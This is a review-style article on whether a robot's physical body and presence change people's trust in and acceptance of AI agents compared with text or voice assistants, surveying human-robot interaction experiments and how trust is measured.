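# Physical embodiment and trust in AI agents: how robots compare with disembodied assistants

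## What is being compared, and how trust and acceptance are measured

Most people encounter artificial intelligence as software, such as text on a phone, a voice from a speaker or sometimes a face on a screen. Some also encounter it as a robot, which has a material body that people can see, approach or touch. Researchers in human-robot interaction call this physical embodiment, and for more than twenty years they have tested whether it changes how people treat an agent. The embodiment hypothesis is the claim that a body measurably affects how people perceive an agent and perform with it.

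Most social robots talk, advise, teach or keep people company, and do no physical work that would require a body. Deng, Mutlu and Matarić (2019), in *Embodiment in Socially Interactive Robots*, reviewed 65 studies from 2003 to 2017 and asked when such a robot is worth having instead of a simpler and cheaper character on a screen. Any answer depends on what a study compares and what it counts as trust.

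### One program delivered five ways

Suppose a company has one AI program that plans holidays. The program can reach customers in five ways and could give identical answers in all five.

| Delivery | What it adds to the row above | What else tends to change |
|---|---|---|
| Text chatbot | (typed words only) | |
| Smart speaker | A voice | Voice quality, pace of the conversation |
| Virtual agent: an animated character on a screen or in virtual reality | A visible body, with a face, gaze and gestures | Quality of the animation, size on the screen |
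| Telepresent robot: a real robot that the person sees only over live video | A real body | Camera angle, picture size, novelty |
| Copresent robot: a robot in the same room | Shared space, with the chance of touch | Size, noise, novelty, price, physical risk |

The chatbot and the smart speaker's assistant are disembodied assistants, meaning people interact with them only through text or voice. The label is a little loose, because a smart speaker is a physical object. Haresamudram, Torre and colleagues (2024) also argue in *Talking body* that speech carries so many human qualities that a voice may itself count as a kind of embodiment.

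The problem is in the right-hand column, because experimenters who replace a speaker with a robot rarely change only the body. In *Botson*, Abu-raddaha, Bellaire and colleagues (2026) built a small 3D-printed robot on the language model GPT-4o and had six people solve a crossword with its help and with the help of a voice-only ChatGPT running the same model. But the robot spoke in a deliberately robotic synthetic voice, kept its replies to about 30 words and listened only after a button was pressed. Participants mentioned the voice and the button when they explained their preferences, so their ratings do not isolate the effect of the body.

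Voices vary widely in how lifelike they sound. Before their main experiment, Haresamudram and colleagues played four voices to 216 listeners, who rated each from artificial to lifelike. On an average rank from 1 to 4, a real human voice scored 3.72, a commercial AI voice 3.03 and a computer's built-in text-to-speech voice 1.73. If a study gave its robot the least lifelike voice and its speaker the most lifelike, differences in people's responses could come from the voice as well as the body. The main experiment avoided this problem by pairing both a speaker and a humanoid robot with each of the four voices. Both appeared on video as the same travel assistant, "Otto".

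The last three rows of the table need similar care. Mollahosseini, Abdollahi and colleagues (2018), in *Role of embodiment and presence in human perception of robots' facial cues*, point out that many experiments compare a virtual agent with a robot in the room and credit the difference to the robot's body. But the robot also shares the room with the person, which could affect the results too. Virtual agents and telepresent robots both appear on a flat screen, so comparing them isolates the effect of a real body. Comparing a telepresent robot with a copresent one isolates the effect of sharing a room. Li (2015), in *The benefit of being physically present*, surveyed 33 experimental works on these three kinds of agent, but Mollahosseini and colleagues note that few of them included all three in one experiment.

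Their solution was a robot called Ryan, whose face is an animation projected onto a mask, so the same animation could appear on a screen, in a video of the robot and on the robot itself. They seated all participants at the same distance and angle and scaled the face in the video to the robot's size. Two compromises remained. The mask is rigid, so Ryan's jaw moves only in the projected image, and the telepresent condition used recordings or still pictures. *The Benefits of Interactions with Physically Present Robots over Video-Displayed Agents* (Bainbridge et al., 2011) used a live video feed, which is closer to the usual meaning of telepresence.

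The effect of novelty is hard to remove from these comparisons. Few people have a robot at home, and interest in a new device fades, so ratings from a single laboratory session may reflect curiosity rather than trust or acceptance. Even a real advantage for the robot has to be large enough to justify the price of the hardware.

### Trust and the words around it

In this report, trust means willingness to depend on an agent when something could go wrong. This definition draws on two older ones. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. It also quotes the management scholars Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), who defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, which is closer to an intention.

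*Trust Us* (Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen, 2024) uses a car navigation system to show how attitude relates to behaviour. A driver may sincerely say that she trusts the system to find the best route at rush hour, yet still take her usual road. In the paper's model, she weighs her attitude about how good the system is against the risk she sees in the situation, then forms an intention to follow it or not. Her behaviour follows that intention, but other factors can still interfere.

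Both definitions require something to be at stake, and a body can change what that is. *A Meta-analysis of Vulnerability and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (McKenna, Ahmad and colleagues, 2024) sorts the vulnerability of people who deal with robots into four kinds. The person may depend on a robot of unknown competence, give it private information, risk money in an economic game, or stand close to a large, heavy machine. A chatbot can involve the first three, but the fourth requires a robot in the room. A factory worker who says he trusts a robot arm may therefore mean mainly that he does not expect it to hit him. The arm may well be a collaborative robot, or cobot, which is an industrial robot that shares a workspace with people without a fixed safety cage.

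Compliance means doing what an agent asks or advises, whether or not one trusts it. Reliance is more passive. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) describes it as letting the system work without correcting it or taking over. With an alarm system, for example, a person complies by acting on an alarm and relies by relaxing while no alarm sounds.

Overtrust is relying on an agent more than its actual reliability warrants. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not intervene when its automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. The opposite error is distrusting a machine that works well, so that its abilities go unused, as when paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers in another of Lee and See's examples. High trust is therefore desirable only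 when the agent deserves it. If a study reports a rise in trust without varying or checking the agent's reliability, readers can't tell whether that trust is warranted.

Acceptance means being willing to use an agent or have it around, and also actually continuing to use it. It overlaps with trust, but someone can trust a robot and have no use for it, and an employee may distrust a machine yet work beside it every day because her employer installed it. *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* points to two general theories of technology use, the Technology Acceptance Model and the Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology, in which factors similar to performance and workload influence whether people intend to use a system.

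Social presence is the feeling of being with another social being rather than using a device. It is easy to confuse with physical presence, which is about where the robot is. A robot in the same room may produce very little social presence, while even a text chat can produce some. *A Systematic Review of Social Presence* (Oh, Bailenson and Welch, 2018) also separates social presence from telepresence in the psychological sense, the feeling of being inside a mediated place such as a virtual room.

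Bhatti and Robert (2023), in *What Does It Mean to Anthropomorphize Robots?*, want researchers to distinguish two meanings of anthropomorphism. Engineers use the word for human-like design, such as a face, arms or a voice, while psychologists use it for people's tendency to attribute human qualities to things. A given robot's design stays the same, but people may attribute more or fewer human qualities to it as they get used to it.

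### Questionnaires

Most trust scales belong to one of two families. Researchers built the first for trust between people, and its wording treats the agent as someone with motives. It has three parts: competence (the agent is able to do the job), benevolence (it has my interests at heart) and integrity (it keeps to principles I accept). The second family is suited to technology and treats the agent as a tool. Its parts correspond roughly one to one with those of the first: functionality (the agent has the features the job needs), helpfulness (it gives adequate help) and reliability (it works the same way each time).

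The choice of scale can affect results. Lankton, McKnight and Tripp (2015), in *Technology, Humanness, and Trust*, found that a scale predicts outcomes more strongly when it matches how human the technology seems. This complicates comparisons between a humanoid robot and a chatbot, since the scale that suits one may suit the other less well. Haresamudram and colleagues addressed this by giving every participant both scales.

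Some scales are also made specifically for robots. The Trust Perception Scale-HRI has 40 items, or 14 in its shorter version. Respondents estimate what percentage of the time a robot will behave in a certain way. In the version in *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), a person who ticks "agree" beside "The robot is reliable" expects it to be reliable 61 to 80 per cent of the time. *Trust in Autonomous Human–Robot Collaboration* (2026) combines items from this scale with items from a scale for industrial work.

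Many researchers write their own questions. *Trust and Trustworthiness from Human-Centered Perspective in HRI* (2025), a systematic review, reports that 26.5 per cent of studies used custom questions and 20.6 per cent used validated tools. Kohn and colleagues found that custom scales were the most common trust measure in research on automation, often a single item such as how much the respondent trusts the system. A single item is quick and may work well enough, but studies that use different custom questions are hard to compare.

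Two other instruments measure people's impressions of an agent, not their trust in it. In the 2009 Godspeed questionnaire, a study's participants rate the agent in front of them on five scales: anthropomorphism, animacy, likeability, perceived intelligence and perceived safety. They place it between pairs of words such as "artificial" and "lifelike". The ABOT database contains pictures of robots and a human-likeness score for each robot, from 0 (not human-like at all) to 100 (just like a human). These scores come from other people's judgements of the pictures, so researchers can use them to describe a robot's design before anyone in their own study has met it.

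### What people say and what they do

These questionnaires all rely on self-report, whereas behavioural measures record what people do. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* uses both. Participants rated statements such as "The system is reliable" on a seven-point scale, and the researchers also calculated how often participants followed the system's advice. Compliance is the share of flagged bags that the screener rejects, so if the system flags 40 bags and the screener rejects 36 of them, compliance is 90 per cent. Reliance is the share of bags passed as clear by the system that the screener also passes. Another common behavioural measure is the trust game, in which a participant decides how much money to send to a partner, knowing that the sum may triple before it arrives and that the partner may keep it.

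Most studies measure trust by self-report. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (2025), a review of research on unsettlingly human-like agents, counts 46 studies that used self-report alone and seven that measured participants' actual decisions or actions. In five of those seven, participants judged a picture or a hypothetical scenario without interacting with an agent.

Ratings of trust and measures of reliance can diverge for several reasons. A busy person may rely on a machine she doubts because she has no attention to spare, while a confident expert may overrule a machine he thinks excellent. People also fall back on their own judgement when a mistake would have serious consequences. Ratings collected after a task depend on memory and reduce a changing attitude to one number. *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* adds that the same decision to rely can come from high trust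 in one person and low trust in another, and that the behaviour doesn't show which. The gap appears often enough that one research team named it the "trust reliance paradox", according to *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*.

People might comply more with a robot than with a chatbot without trusting it more, or trust it more without complying more. Video studies deserve particular caution. Haresamudram and colleagues showed people a three-minute film of someone else booking a trip and asked them to imagine being the customer. This method let them recruit 800 people, and they cite earlier work in which video and live studies gave comparable results, but the participants had no trip of their own at stake.

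### Reading the numbers

Different studies use different scales, so researchers convert their results to a common unit, the standardised difference (d). This is the gap between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread. If people who used a robot rate their trust at 5.2 out of 7 on average, people who used a speaker rate it at 4.8, and the standard deviation is 1.0, then d is 0.4. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. With bell-shaped scores, a d of 0.4 means that the groups still overlap heavily, with about 66 per cent of the robot group scoring above the speaker group's average, compared with 50 per cent if there were no effect.

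A correlation, r, measures how closely two quantities move together, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relation. It can show, for example, whether people who find a robot more human-like also trust it more. With two groups of equal size, a d of 0.4 corresponds to an r of about 0.2.

Every such figure is an estimate from a sample. A 95 per cent confidence interval is a range produced by a method that would capture the true value in 95 of 100 repeated studies. The interval around a d of 0.4 runs from roughly −0.16 to 0.96 with 25 people in each group, and from about 0.26 to 0.54 with 400 in each group.

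The smaller study would report "no significant difference" because its interval includes zero. This doesn't show that people trust the robot and speaker equally, since the interval also includes a large advantage for the robot. To show that two agents are equal for practical purposes, researchers must choose a difference too small to matter, then find that the whole interval lies within that distance of zero. This requires many participants, and experiments with robots tend to have few.

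A meta-analysis pools many studies into one average effect. Heterogeneity is the degree to which their results differ by more than chance would produce. If half the studies find a d of 0.6 and the other half −0.2, the average is 0.2, which none of them found. High heterogeneity usually means that the effect depends on other factors, such as the task, the type of robot or the measure, in which case the average alone is a poor guide to any particular case.

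### Four views

Researchers interpret the evidence in four main ways. Some think a robot in the room earns more trust than the same agent on a screen or through a speaker. Others think an agent's behaviour, above all its reliability, matters much more than whether it has a body. Others think the effect of a body depends on how the robot looks and what people need it to do. Some also warn that a body can lead people to obey and trust an agent more than they should.

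## The view that a robot in the room earns more trust

Researchers at four American universities built much of the case for physical presence between 2003 and 2012. Cory Kidd and Cynthia Breazeal worked at MIT, Joshua Wainer and Maja Matarić at the University of Southern California, Sara Kiesler at Carnegie Mellon and Brian Scassellati at Yale. They were designing robots to teach, coach and advise people, and expected people to take a robot more seriously when it was in front of them.

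Kidd (2003), in *Sociable Robots*, contrasted robots that serve as tools with robots that act as partners. A surgical robot is a tool because the surgeon directly controls it. A household robot that understands a request to take out the rubbish and does so by itself is closer to a partner, and people have to depend on it without supervising each step. In *Effect of a Robot on User Perceptions*, Kidd and Breazeal (2004) argued that people must therefore see such a robot as trustworthy, though they admitted that designers didn't know how to create that impression. They suspected that nearness would help, because earlier studies had found that people, and even computers, influence decisions more from close by than from far away.

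### How sharing a room could lead to trust

Suppose a robot sits with a woman at her kitchen table, helping her sort tablets from their bottles into a weekly pill box. When the robot turns its head towards a bottle or points at it, she can see which one it means. A character on a screen can name the bottle, but she will find it harder to tell where in her kitchen the character is looking.

Because the robot responds to things around her, she may start to feel that someone is there with her, a feeling called social presence. She then treats the exchange more like a conversation with a person, so she pays attention, enjoys it and comes to like the robot. Liking the robot makes her more willing to believe what it tells her, and eventually to take the tablet it recommends.

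*Comparing a Computer Agent with a Humanoid Robot* (Powers, Kiesler and colleagues, 2007) bases its version of this argument on research about people. Another person's presence is physiologically arousing, which speeds up responses but can distract people and make them less accurate. It also makes people worry about being judged, so they conform more and reveal less. People bond more easily with those they meet face to face than with distant colleagues. If robots have similar effects, a copresent robot should influence people more than a virtual agent does, but people should tell it less about themselves.

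Any step in this chain could fail even if the others succeed. The woman might read the robot's gaze perfectly but not feel that she has company, or she might enjoy its company but still check the label on the bottle.

Some direct evidence suggests that sharing a room with a robot makes communication easier. Mollahosseini and colleagues measured how accurately people read the face of their robot, Ryan. People judged its eye gaze and some of its expressions more accurately in person than when they saw the robot or its animated version on a flat screen. Gaze is hard to read from a flat picture because a portrait that looks straight out seems to look at viewers wherever they stand. Neither the body nor the shared room helped people read speech from Ryan's lips, possibly in part because its jaw is rigid. The experiments tested only perception, so they can't show whether people who read Ryan's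 face better also trusted it more.

### What the early experiments found

In Kidd and Breazeal's first experiment, each of 32 participants sat across a table from a pair of robotic eyes, an animated copy of those eyes on a monitor, and a human experimenter, one at a time and in varying order. A panel with an opening of about 3 by 7 inches hid everything but the eyes. One computer program controlled both the robotic and the animated eyes. A recorded female voice made nine requests, such as to move a block off the table, while the eyes looked down at the block.

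Participants found the robot more enjoyable, more credible and more informative than the animation. Overall, they rated it only marginally differently from the human. But they didn't rate the robot as significantly fairer or more reliable than the animation, and of these qualities, reliability is the closest to trust in the sense of being willing to depend on something. The result is therefore better evidence that people believed the robot's information than that they would have relied on it.

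Only 32 people took part, but the statistical tests had more than 2,300 degrees of freedom, roughly the number of independent pieces of information behind a result. Kidd and Breazeal seem to have counted each questionnaire answer separately. One person's answers tend to be similar, so unless the analysis allowed for this, the evidence is weaker than it looks.

Wainer and Matarić's group used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. A robot coached the player from the same room, over a video link or as a computer simulation. *The role of physical embodiment in human-robot interaction* (Wainer, Feil-Seifer and colleagues, 2006) described a pilot with 13 people, in which the coach's form affected how much they enjoyed the task and how attentive they thought the coach was. *Embodiment and Human-Robot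 Interaction* (Wainer, Feil-Seifer and colleagues, 2007) reported that 32 people found the robot in the room the most helpful, watchful and enjoyable of the three. That fits the idea that a body makes an agent seem attentive. However, a bad tip would waste only a little of the player's time, so these ratings are weak evidence about trust when something could go wrong.

Powers and colleagues came closer to studying trust by using a health interview. They randomly assigned 113 people to one of four versions of the Nursebot Pearl, a robot about 4 feet 5 inches tall. One group saw a virtual agent modelled on Pearl, shown on a computer monitor, and another saw the same agent projected on a large screen. A third saw a live, roughly life-size projection of the real robot, which was in another room. The last sat just over a metre from the robot itself. In each version, Pearl asked aloud about exercise,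 diet and flossing, and about more awkward matters, such as whether the person had ever said something to hurt someone's feelings. Participants typed their answers.

| Average result | Virtual agent, monitor | Virtual agent, large screen | Telepresent robot | Copresent robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 19 | 19 | 38 | 37 |
| Sense of presence | 4.2 | 3.9 | 4.3 | 5.0 |
| Rated trustworthiness | 3.64 | 3.89 | 4.04 | 4.33 |
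| Rated competence | 4.70 | 4.69 | 5.05 | 5.34 |
| Minutes spent talking | 12.6 | 13.0 | 13.8 | 13.7 |
| Words disclosed about their own bad behaviour | 28.6 | 22.6 | 16.3 | 15.7 |

The ratings follow the predicted order closely. Participants felt the most presence with the robot in the room and rated it the most trustworthy. Size doesn't explain this, because the projected agent's head was more than twice as tall as the robot's, yet people rated that agent about the same as the small one on the monitor.

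Based on the standard errors in the paper, trustworthiness ratings had a standard deviation of about 1. The copresent robot led the agent on the monitor by about 0.7 standard deviations, which is fairly large, and the telepresent robot by about 0.3. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the smaller gap runs from about −0.15 to 0.73 rating points, so the true difference in trustworthiness could be zero. But when Powers and colleagues tested six personality ratings together, the copresent robot scored significantly higher than the telepresent one.

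People who liked the robot better didn't necessarily remember more of what it told them. Powers and colleagues asked participants to recall the suggestions they had heard for keeping the mind active. Those who had talked to a virtual agent recalled 2.5 on average, compared with 2 for those who had talked to the telepresent robot and 1.4 for those in the room with the robot. The researchers suspected that the robot had distracted participants.

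It is unclear whether anyone acted on the health advice. While participants filled in the final questionnaire, the experimenter offered them a bowl of candy bars and health bars. Powers and colleagues found no difference between the groups in the calories of candy eaten, and only a weak tendency for the copresent robot to produce stronger intentions to exercise, floss and eat well. Yet Kiesler and the same co-authors published another paper in 2008, which others cite as finding that people were more likely to choose a healthy snack after advice from the copresent robot. The two papers appear to describe the same experiment, since Wright's (2021) summary of the later one, *Anthropomorphic interactions with a robot and robot-like agent*, gives the same four conditions and the same instruction to participants. Both findings can be true, because someone may pick a health bar and still eat as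 much candy as everyone else. But an effect that appears in only one of two measures of snacking is weak evidence of a change in behaviour.

The best-known behavioural result comes from teaching. In *The Physical Presence of a Robot Tutor Increases Cognitive Learning Gains* (2012), Leyzberg, Spaulding and colleagues asked 100 people to solve four nonograms, logic puzzles in which numbers beside a grid show which squares to shade. Three times per puzzle, a tutor interrupted with a recorded tip lasting 21 to 47 seconds. The tutor was Keepon, a small yellow snowman-shaped robot that turned its head to follow the mouse cursor and looked at the screen when it mentioned an example. Some participants had Keepon beside them, some saw it on video and some heard only its voice; in all three groups, software chose tips to suit each player's weaknesses. A fourth group had Keepon in the room but received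 random tips, and a fifth had no tutor. The last puzzle was the first one turned on its side, so the researchers could measure each person's improvement.

On that last puzzle, people with the robot in the room took 7.6 minutes on average, compared with 8.7 for the video, 9.1 for the voice and 11.6 for no tutor. Leyzberg and colleagues reported that the robot group was significantly faster than both the video and the voice groups. Their p-value for the comparison with video was 0.03, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 3 times in 100. Their printed averages and standard deviations don't support that figure. With about 19 people in each group, an ordinary test on those numbers gives roughly 0.2.

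They also reported that the robot group improved by 5.8 minutes between the first and last puzzles, compared with 3.9 for the video group. But the robot group's averages for those two puzzles imply an improvement of 5.1 minutes. The researchers may have left a participant out of one of the calculations. The results favour the robot throughout, but they are less decisive than the paper's title suggests.

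Leyzberg and colleagues suggested several reasons why the robot may have helped, but didn't claim to know the cause. People may pay more attention to something new, see a teacher with a body as having more authority, or feel more peer pressure with a robot in the room. However, the researchers noted that the presence of other people can worsen performance on demanding mental tasks. People in all the groups said they understood the tips about equally well. Trust is another possible reason for taking a tip more seriously, but none of the measures distinguishes it from the other explanations.

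### The body or the shared room?

Kidd and Breazeal saw that the results of their first experiment had two possible explanations. People might have responded to the robotic eyes because the eyes were nearby, or because they were real, wherever they were, while the animated eyes were fictional.

In a second experiment, a new robot, with a face and a body that could lean across the table, talked to 82 people for four or five minutes. Half had the robot in front of them, and the other half saw it live on a 20-inch television, turned on its side and placed where the robot would have stood. Some participants did a survival exercise with the robot, and others listened to it read a lesson and then answered its questions. On eight scales, including trustworthiness, reliability and engagement, the researchers found no significant difference between the robot in the room and the robot on television.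 They concluded that what matters is that the robot physically exists somewhere.

That conclusion goes further than the data allow. With about 41 people in each group, even an observed difference of zero would have a confidence interval of about 0.43 standard deviations on either side. The shared room could still have had a modest effect, larger than the 0.3 that separated Pearl in the room from Pearl on video. The second experiment also had no animated character, so Kidd and Breazeal never compared a distant robot directly with a fictional one and reached their answer by ruling out the alternative.

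Bainbridge and colleagues reached a different answer with a humanoid robot that asked people to help it move books. Participants readily greeted the robot and did what it asked, whether they met it in person or over live video. But when it made the unusual request to throw books away, people were more likely to comply if it was in the room with them. They also gave the robot more personal space when it was physically present. The difference remained when the researchers added three-dimensional information to the video to test whether people watching had been unable to tell where the robot was pointing.

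The two studies may conflict less than they seem to. Kidd and Breazeal asked for opinions after a short conversation, and half of their participants spent much of it listening to a lesson. In the book experiment, people had to walk around a room and handle objects in it. If physical presence works through shared space, as its supporters say, it should matter more in that kind of task.

Most of the other experiments favour having the robot in the room. Wainer and colleagues found that people preferred the copresent robot to the same robot over video. In the puzzle experiment, putting Keepon on video saved only 0.4 minutes compared with the voice alone, and bringing it into the room saved another 1.1 minutes. Ryan's gaze was easier to read in person, but a video of its real head had no such advantage. Mollahosseini and colleagues also list comparisons of a copresent robot with a screen version,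 including a 2006 experiment by Lee and colleagues, and most of these found that presence improved the interaction. Li surveyed many of these studies and also gave more weight to presence than to the body.

The health interview complicates this view. People talked longer to the real robot than to the virtual agents and told it less about their own bad behaviour. Both results were almost the same whether the robot was in the room or on a screen. Kidd and Breazeal's explanation predicts this pattern. People may become guarded when they know the machine is real, but feel warmer towards it only when it is in the room with them. The virtual-agent groups were small, with 19 people each, so the idea that a real body and its presence in the room have separate effects is only a reasonable guess.

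### Does obeying an odd request show trust?

Bainbridge and colleagues treated the request to throw books away as a test of trust, reasoning that someone who does something strange and slightly wasteful because a robot asks must trust that it has a good reason. But people also comply with odd requests for other reasons.

Weerawardhana, Akintunde and colleagues (2024), in *More Than Trust*, set out to find those reasons. They noticed that researchers often ask people who have obeyed a robot whether they trusted it, which encourages them to say yes. So they asked people why they had complied, without using the word "trust". In one of their three studies, 46 people watched videos of an unfamiliar robot giving an instruction, then said whether they would follow it. The robot was either TIAGo, which has a roughly human shape, or the Turtlebot, a small box on wheels.

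With TIAGo, 93 per cent of participants said they would follow the robot to an assembly point during a fire alarm. Only 25 per cent would hand over identity documents, and 66 per cent would unplug an internet cable from another robot. Many of those who agreed had invented a job for the robot, such as checking whether visitors were allowed in the building. In a separate online study with the same fire scenario, some people said they would follow the robot because they didn't know where else to go.

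Weerawardhana and colleagues drew on Lee and See's idea that trust involves a risky choice. In the fire scenario people face risk but may not feel they have a choice, while with the cable they have a choice but don't feel much risk. Only the request for identity documents clearly involved both, and most people refused it. Because the decisions were hypothetical and the researchers didn't measure trust with a standard questionnaire, the study can't show how much of the compliance came from trust. It does show that compliance alone isn't enough to establish trust, which is also a problem for studies in which people obey robots in emergencies.

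By this standard, the books are a poor test. Participants can refuse, but they lose little by agreeing, because the books belong to someone else. They can also assume that the researchers planned the request and won't mind. People do look for reasons behind a robot's odd behaviour. Lebrun, Vonasch and Bartneck (2024) found that people imagined hidden catches, or "phantom costs", in offers that seemed too generous, including when a robot made the offer, both on a screen and in person. Participants could surely imagine a hidden purpose behind a wasteful request too.

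Supporters of physical presence can reasonably reply that participants in the video condition also knew they were in an experiment, and could also have been polite or assumed that the request had a purpose. These motives explain why people comply at all, but they don't obviously explain why more people complied with the robot in the room. A sceptic has to argue that presence strengthens one of these motives, which is quite plausible. Refusing someone face to face is more awkward than refusing them over video, and a robot that researchers took the trouble to install in the room may seem to have more of their authority. The experiment is therefore good evidence that sharing a room gives a robot more influence, but much weaker evidence that the influence comes from trust.

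Personal space is even harder to interpret. People may step back from a robot out of respect, as they would from a stranger, or because it could hit them, which a picture on a screen cannot do.

Of these early experiments, the health interview came closest to asking people to take a personal risk, because admitting to bad behaviour exposes them to judgement. Participants rated the copresent robot most trustworthy but told it the least. Powers and colleagues think people worried more about what the robot would think of them. If so, the robot's social presence both raised people's opinion of it and made them less willing to confide in it.

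## The view that behaviour and reliability matter more than a body

People who hold this view think most trust depends on what an agent does, especially how often it gets things right, and that a body matters mainly when it changes what the agent can do. For example, suppose a hospital offers directions from a talking robot in the lobby and from an app. If either one sends a visitor to the wrong ward twice, she will probably use the other the third time.

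Proponents of this view argue that people can respond socially to machines that have no face or limbs, and that how well a machine performs affects trust more than how it is built.

### Computers as social actors

The first part of this view goes back to the early 1990s, when Clifford Nass and Byron Reeves, communication researchers at Stanford University, tested whether people follow the same rules with computers that they follow with each other. *Computers Are Social Actors* (Nass, 1992) described experiments in which people judged how well computers had performed and applied the rule that praise of others is more valid, and friendlier, than self-praise.

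The best-known experiment tested whether people are polite to computers. Students tend to judge a lesson more kindly when their teacher asks about it than when someone else does. Nass's group recruited expert computer users, who had no reason to think a computer deserved politeness. A computer with a voice tutored them and, after a test, assessed their performance and praised its own. They then answered 21 questions about how well it had done. A third of the participants answered on the same computer, a third on another computer across the room and a third on paper. Those who used the computer that had taught them rated it significantly higher. A follow-up with text-only computers produced the same pattern, although participants insisted that they hadn't been polite to a machine. All the participants rated ordinary desktop computers, so a lifelike body can't explain the result.

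In other experiments, people preferred computers that flattered them, thought better of a computer labelled as their teammate, and applied gender stereotypes to computers with male or female voices. Reeves and Nass summarised this research in their 1996 book *The Media Equation*, whose title refers to the idea that "media equals real life". In *Social and Natural Interfaces*, Nass and Reeves (1997) claimed that all people expect computers to obey a wide range of social rules.

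Later theorists narrowed the claim. Haresamudram and colleagues list two conditions that a machine must meet before people treat it socially. It must give social cues, such as speech, and seem to have some agency. A chatbot can meet both conditions. A robot's face adds another cue, so a body could strengthen the response, but the theory doesn't require a body.

The original findings haven't held up consistently. Haresamudram and colleagues cite Schaumburg, who pointed out in 2001 that researchers couldn't always reproduce the results, and Fischer, who found in 2011 that people don't always treat even social robots as social actors. In 2023, Heyselaar repeated the original study and found that people no longer treated desktop computers as if they were human. She suggested that the theory may apply only to new technology, and that people stop responding socially once they understand a machine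 better.

Defenders reply that robots and voice assistants meet the two conditions much better than a desktop computer does, because designers build them for social interaction. That is a reasonable answer to Heyselaar's result, but if social responses fade with familiarity, much of what people feel towards today's chatbots may fade, and the same could happen with robots.

Being polite to a computer also doesn't mean trusting it. A participant who gives a computer an extra point on a questionnaire doesn't depend on it for anything. These experiments show that people can respond socially to a machine without a human-like body, but the claim about trust needs other evidence.

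### What changes people's trust in robots

Soldiers' accounts of two military robots suggest that performance explains why they trusted one and not the other, since both had bodies. In 2007, the US military sent an armed robot called SWORD to Iraq. Soldiers never used it in the field, because malfunctions had made it move unexpectedly and they didn't trust it to be safe. By contrast, a bomb disposal unit named its robot Sgt. Talon and awarded it promotions and Purple Hearts for its work.

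*A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hancock, Billings and colleagues, 2011) pooled the research available at the time. The researchers found 29 empirical studies from 1996 to 2010, of which 11 provided usable experimental results and 10 provided correlations. They grouped influences on trust into those related to the robot, the person and the environment, which includes the team and the task. They divided the robot's influences into performance, such as its reliability, false alarms and failures, and attributes, such as its personality, its human-like design and how close it is to the person.

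| Influence on trust | Average effect in experiments, d (studies) | Average correlation, r (studies) |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's performance | 0.71 (2) | 0.34 (5) |
| Robot's attributes | 0.47 (8) | 0.03 (5) |
| Environment | 0.47 (5) | 0.11 (4) |
| Person | −0.02 (2) | 0.09 (7) |

Performance ranks first in both columns, and Hancock and colleagues concluded that it influences trust the most. Supporters of this view often rely on that conclusion, but the numbers support it less strongly than the ranking suggests.

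Hancock and colleagues warn that their experimental figure for performance comes from only two studies. Those studies had 554 participants in total and found similar effects, 0.71 and 0.74. A rough calculation from the sample sizes gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.54 to 0.88. This overlaps with the published interval for attributes, 0.28 to 0.65, so the difference between the averages could be due to chance.

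The correlations show a wider gap, but results varied enormously across the five performance studies. The published interval, 0.25 to 0.43, reflects the number of participants and barely accounts for that variation. An interval that accounted for it would include zero.

Even with better data, the ranking would be hard to interpret, because an effect size depends on how much the experimenters changed each factor. A robot that fails half the time will lose more trust than one that fails a tenth of the time, and moving a robot from two metres away to one may affect trust very little. If the experimenters had changed reliability slightly and appearance drastically, the order might have reversed.

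The meta-analysis also doesn't compare having a body with having none. Hancock and colleagues excluded studies of automated decision aids that weren't robots, and they noted that few if any researchers had directly compared trust in robots with trust in other automation. They did include some of the research on physical presence, such as Kidd and Breazeal's experiments and an early report of the experiment in which a robot asked people to throw books away. Since they counted proximity as an attribute, the 0.47 in the table is partly evidence for the rival view. That average effect is close to medium, so it doesn't support the claim that only performance matters.

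Hancock and a mostly new team updated the analysis in 2021 in *Evolving Trust in Robots*. They kept the three broad categories and identified factors in each that significantly affect trust. Because these included factors related to the person, the near-zero result for that category in 2011 probably reflected how little research existed then. The update is a better guide to the range of things that affect trust, and it makes a simple comparison of performance and appearance seem less useful.

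### A faulty robot that people still obeyed

The trust ratings in the 2011 meta-analysis were almost all self-reported, and a robot's mistakes might affect how much people say they trust it without affecting what they do.

Salem, Lakatos and colleagues (2015) tested this in *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?* They invited 40 people to meet a companion robot in a home. The robot behaved correctly with some participants and made obvious mistakes with others. It also made unusual requests, such as asking them to throw away unopened letters or pour orange juice on a plant.

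People who met the faulty robot rated it as less reliable and less trustworthy, as this view predicts. But the mistakes didn't substantially change whether people did what it asked. The type of request mattered more. People's willingness to comply depended significantly on whether they could undo the action afterwards.

This result counts against the view that reliability controls how people behave towards a robot. One reply is that participants had little at stake, as with the earlier request to throw books away. Another is that the robot's mistakes gave them little reason to doubt its requests, since a robot that is bad at finding its way around a house might still know which letters its owner wants to discard. The study also had so few participants that it could have missed a moderate difference in compliance.

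All of these replies are plausible, but they narrow the view. Performance clearly changed what people said about the robot, but its effect on what they did was too small to detect. The result also does not show that the robot's body made people obey, because nobody received the same requests from a speaker or a phone.

### Behaviour that needs a body

Some researchers question whether "body" and "behaviour" are separate. In *Are Robots Embodied?*, the cognitive scientist Tom Ziemke distinguished five notions of embodiment, including physical embodiment. The loosest is structural coupling, which requires only that an agent and its environment can affect each other. By that standard, a chatbot could count as embodied in its conversation, because each message changes its next reply and each reply can change what the user does.

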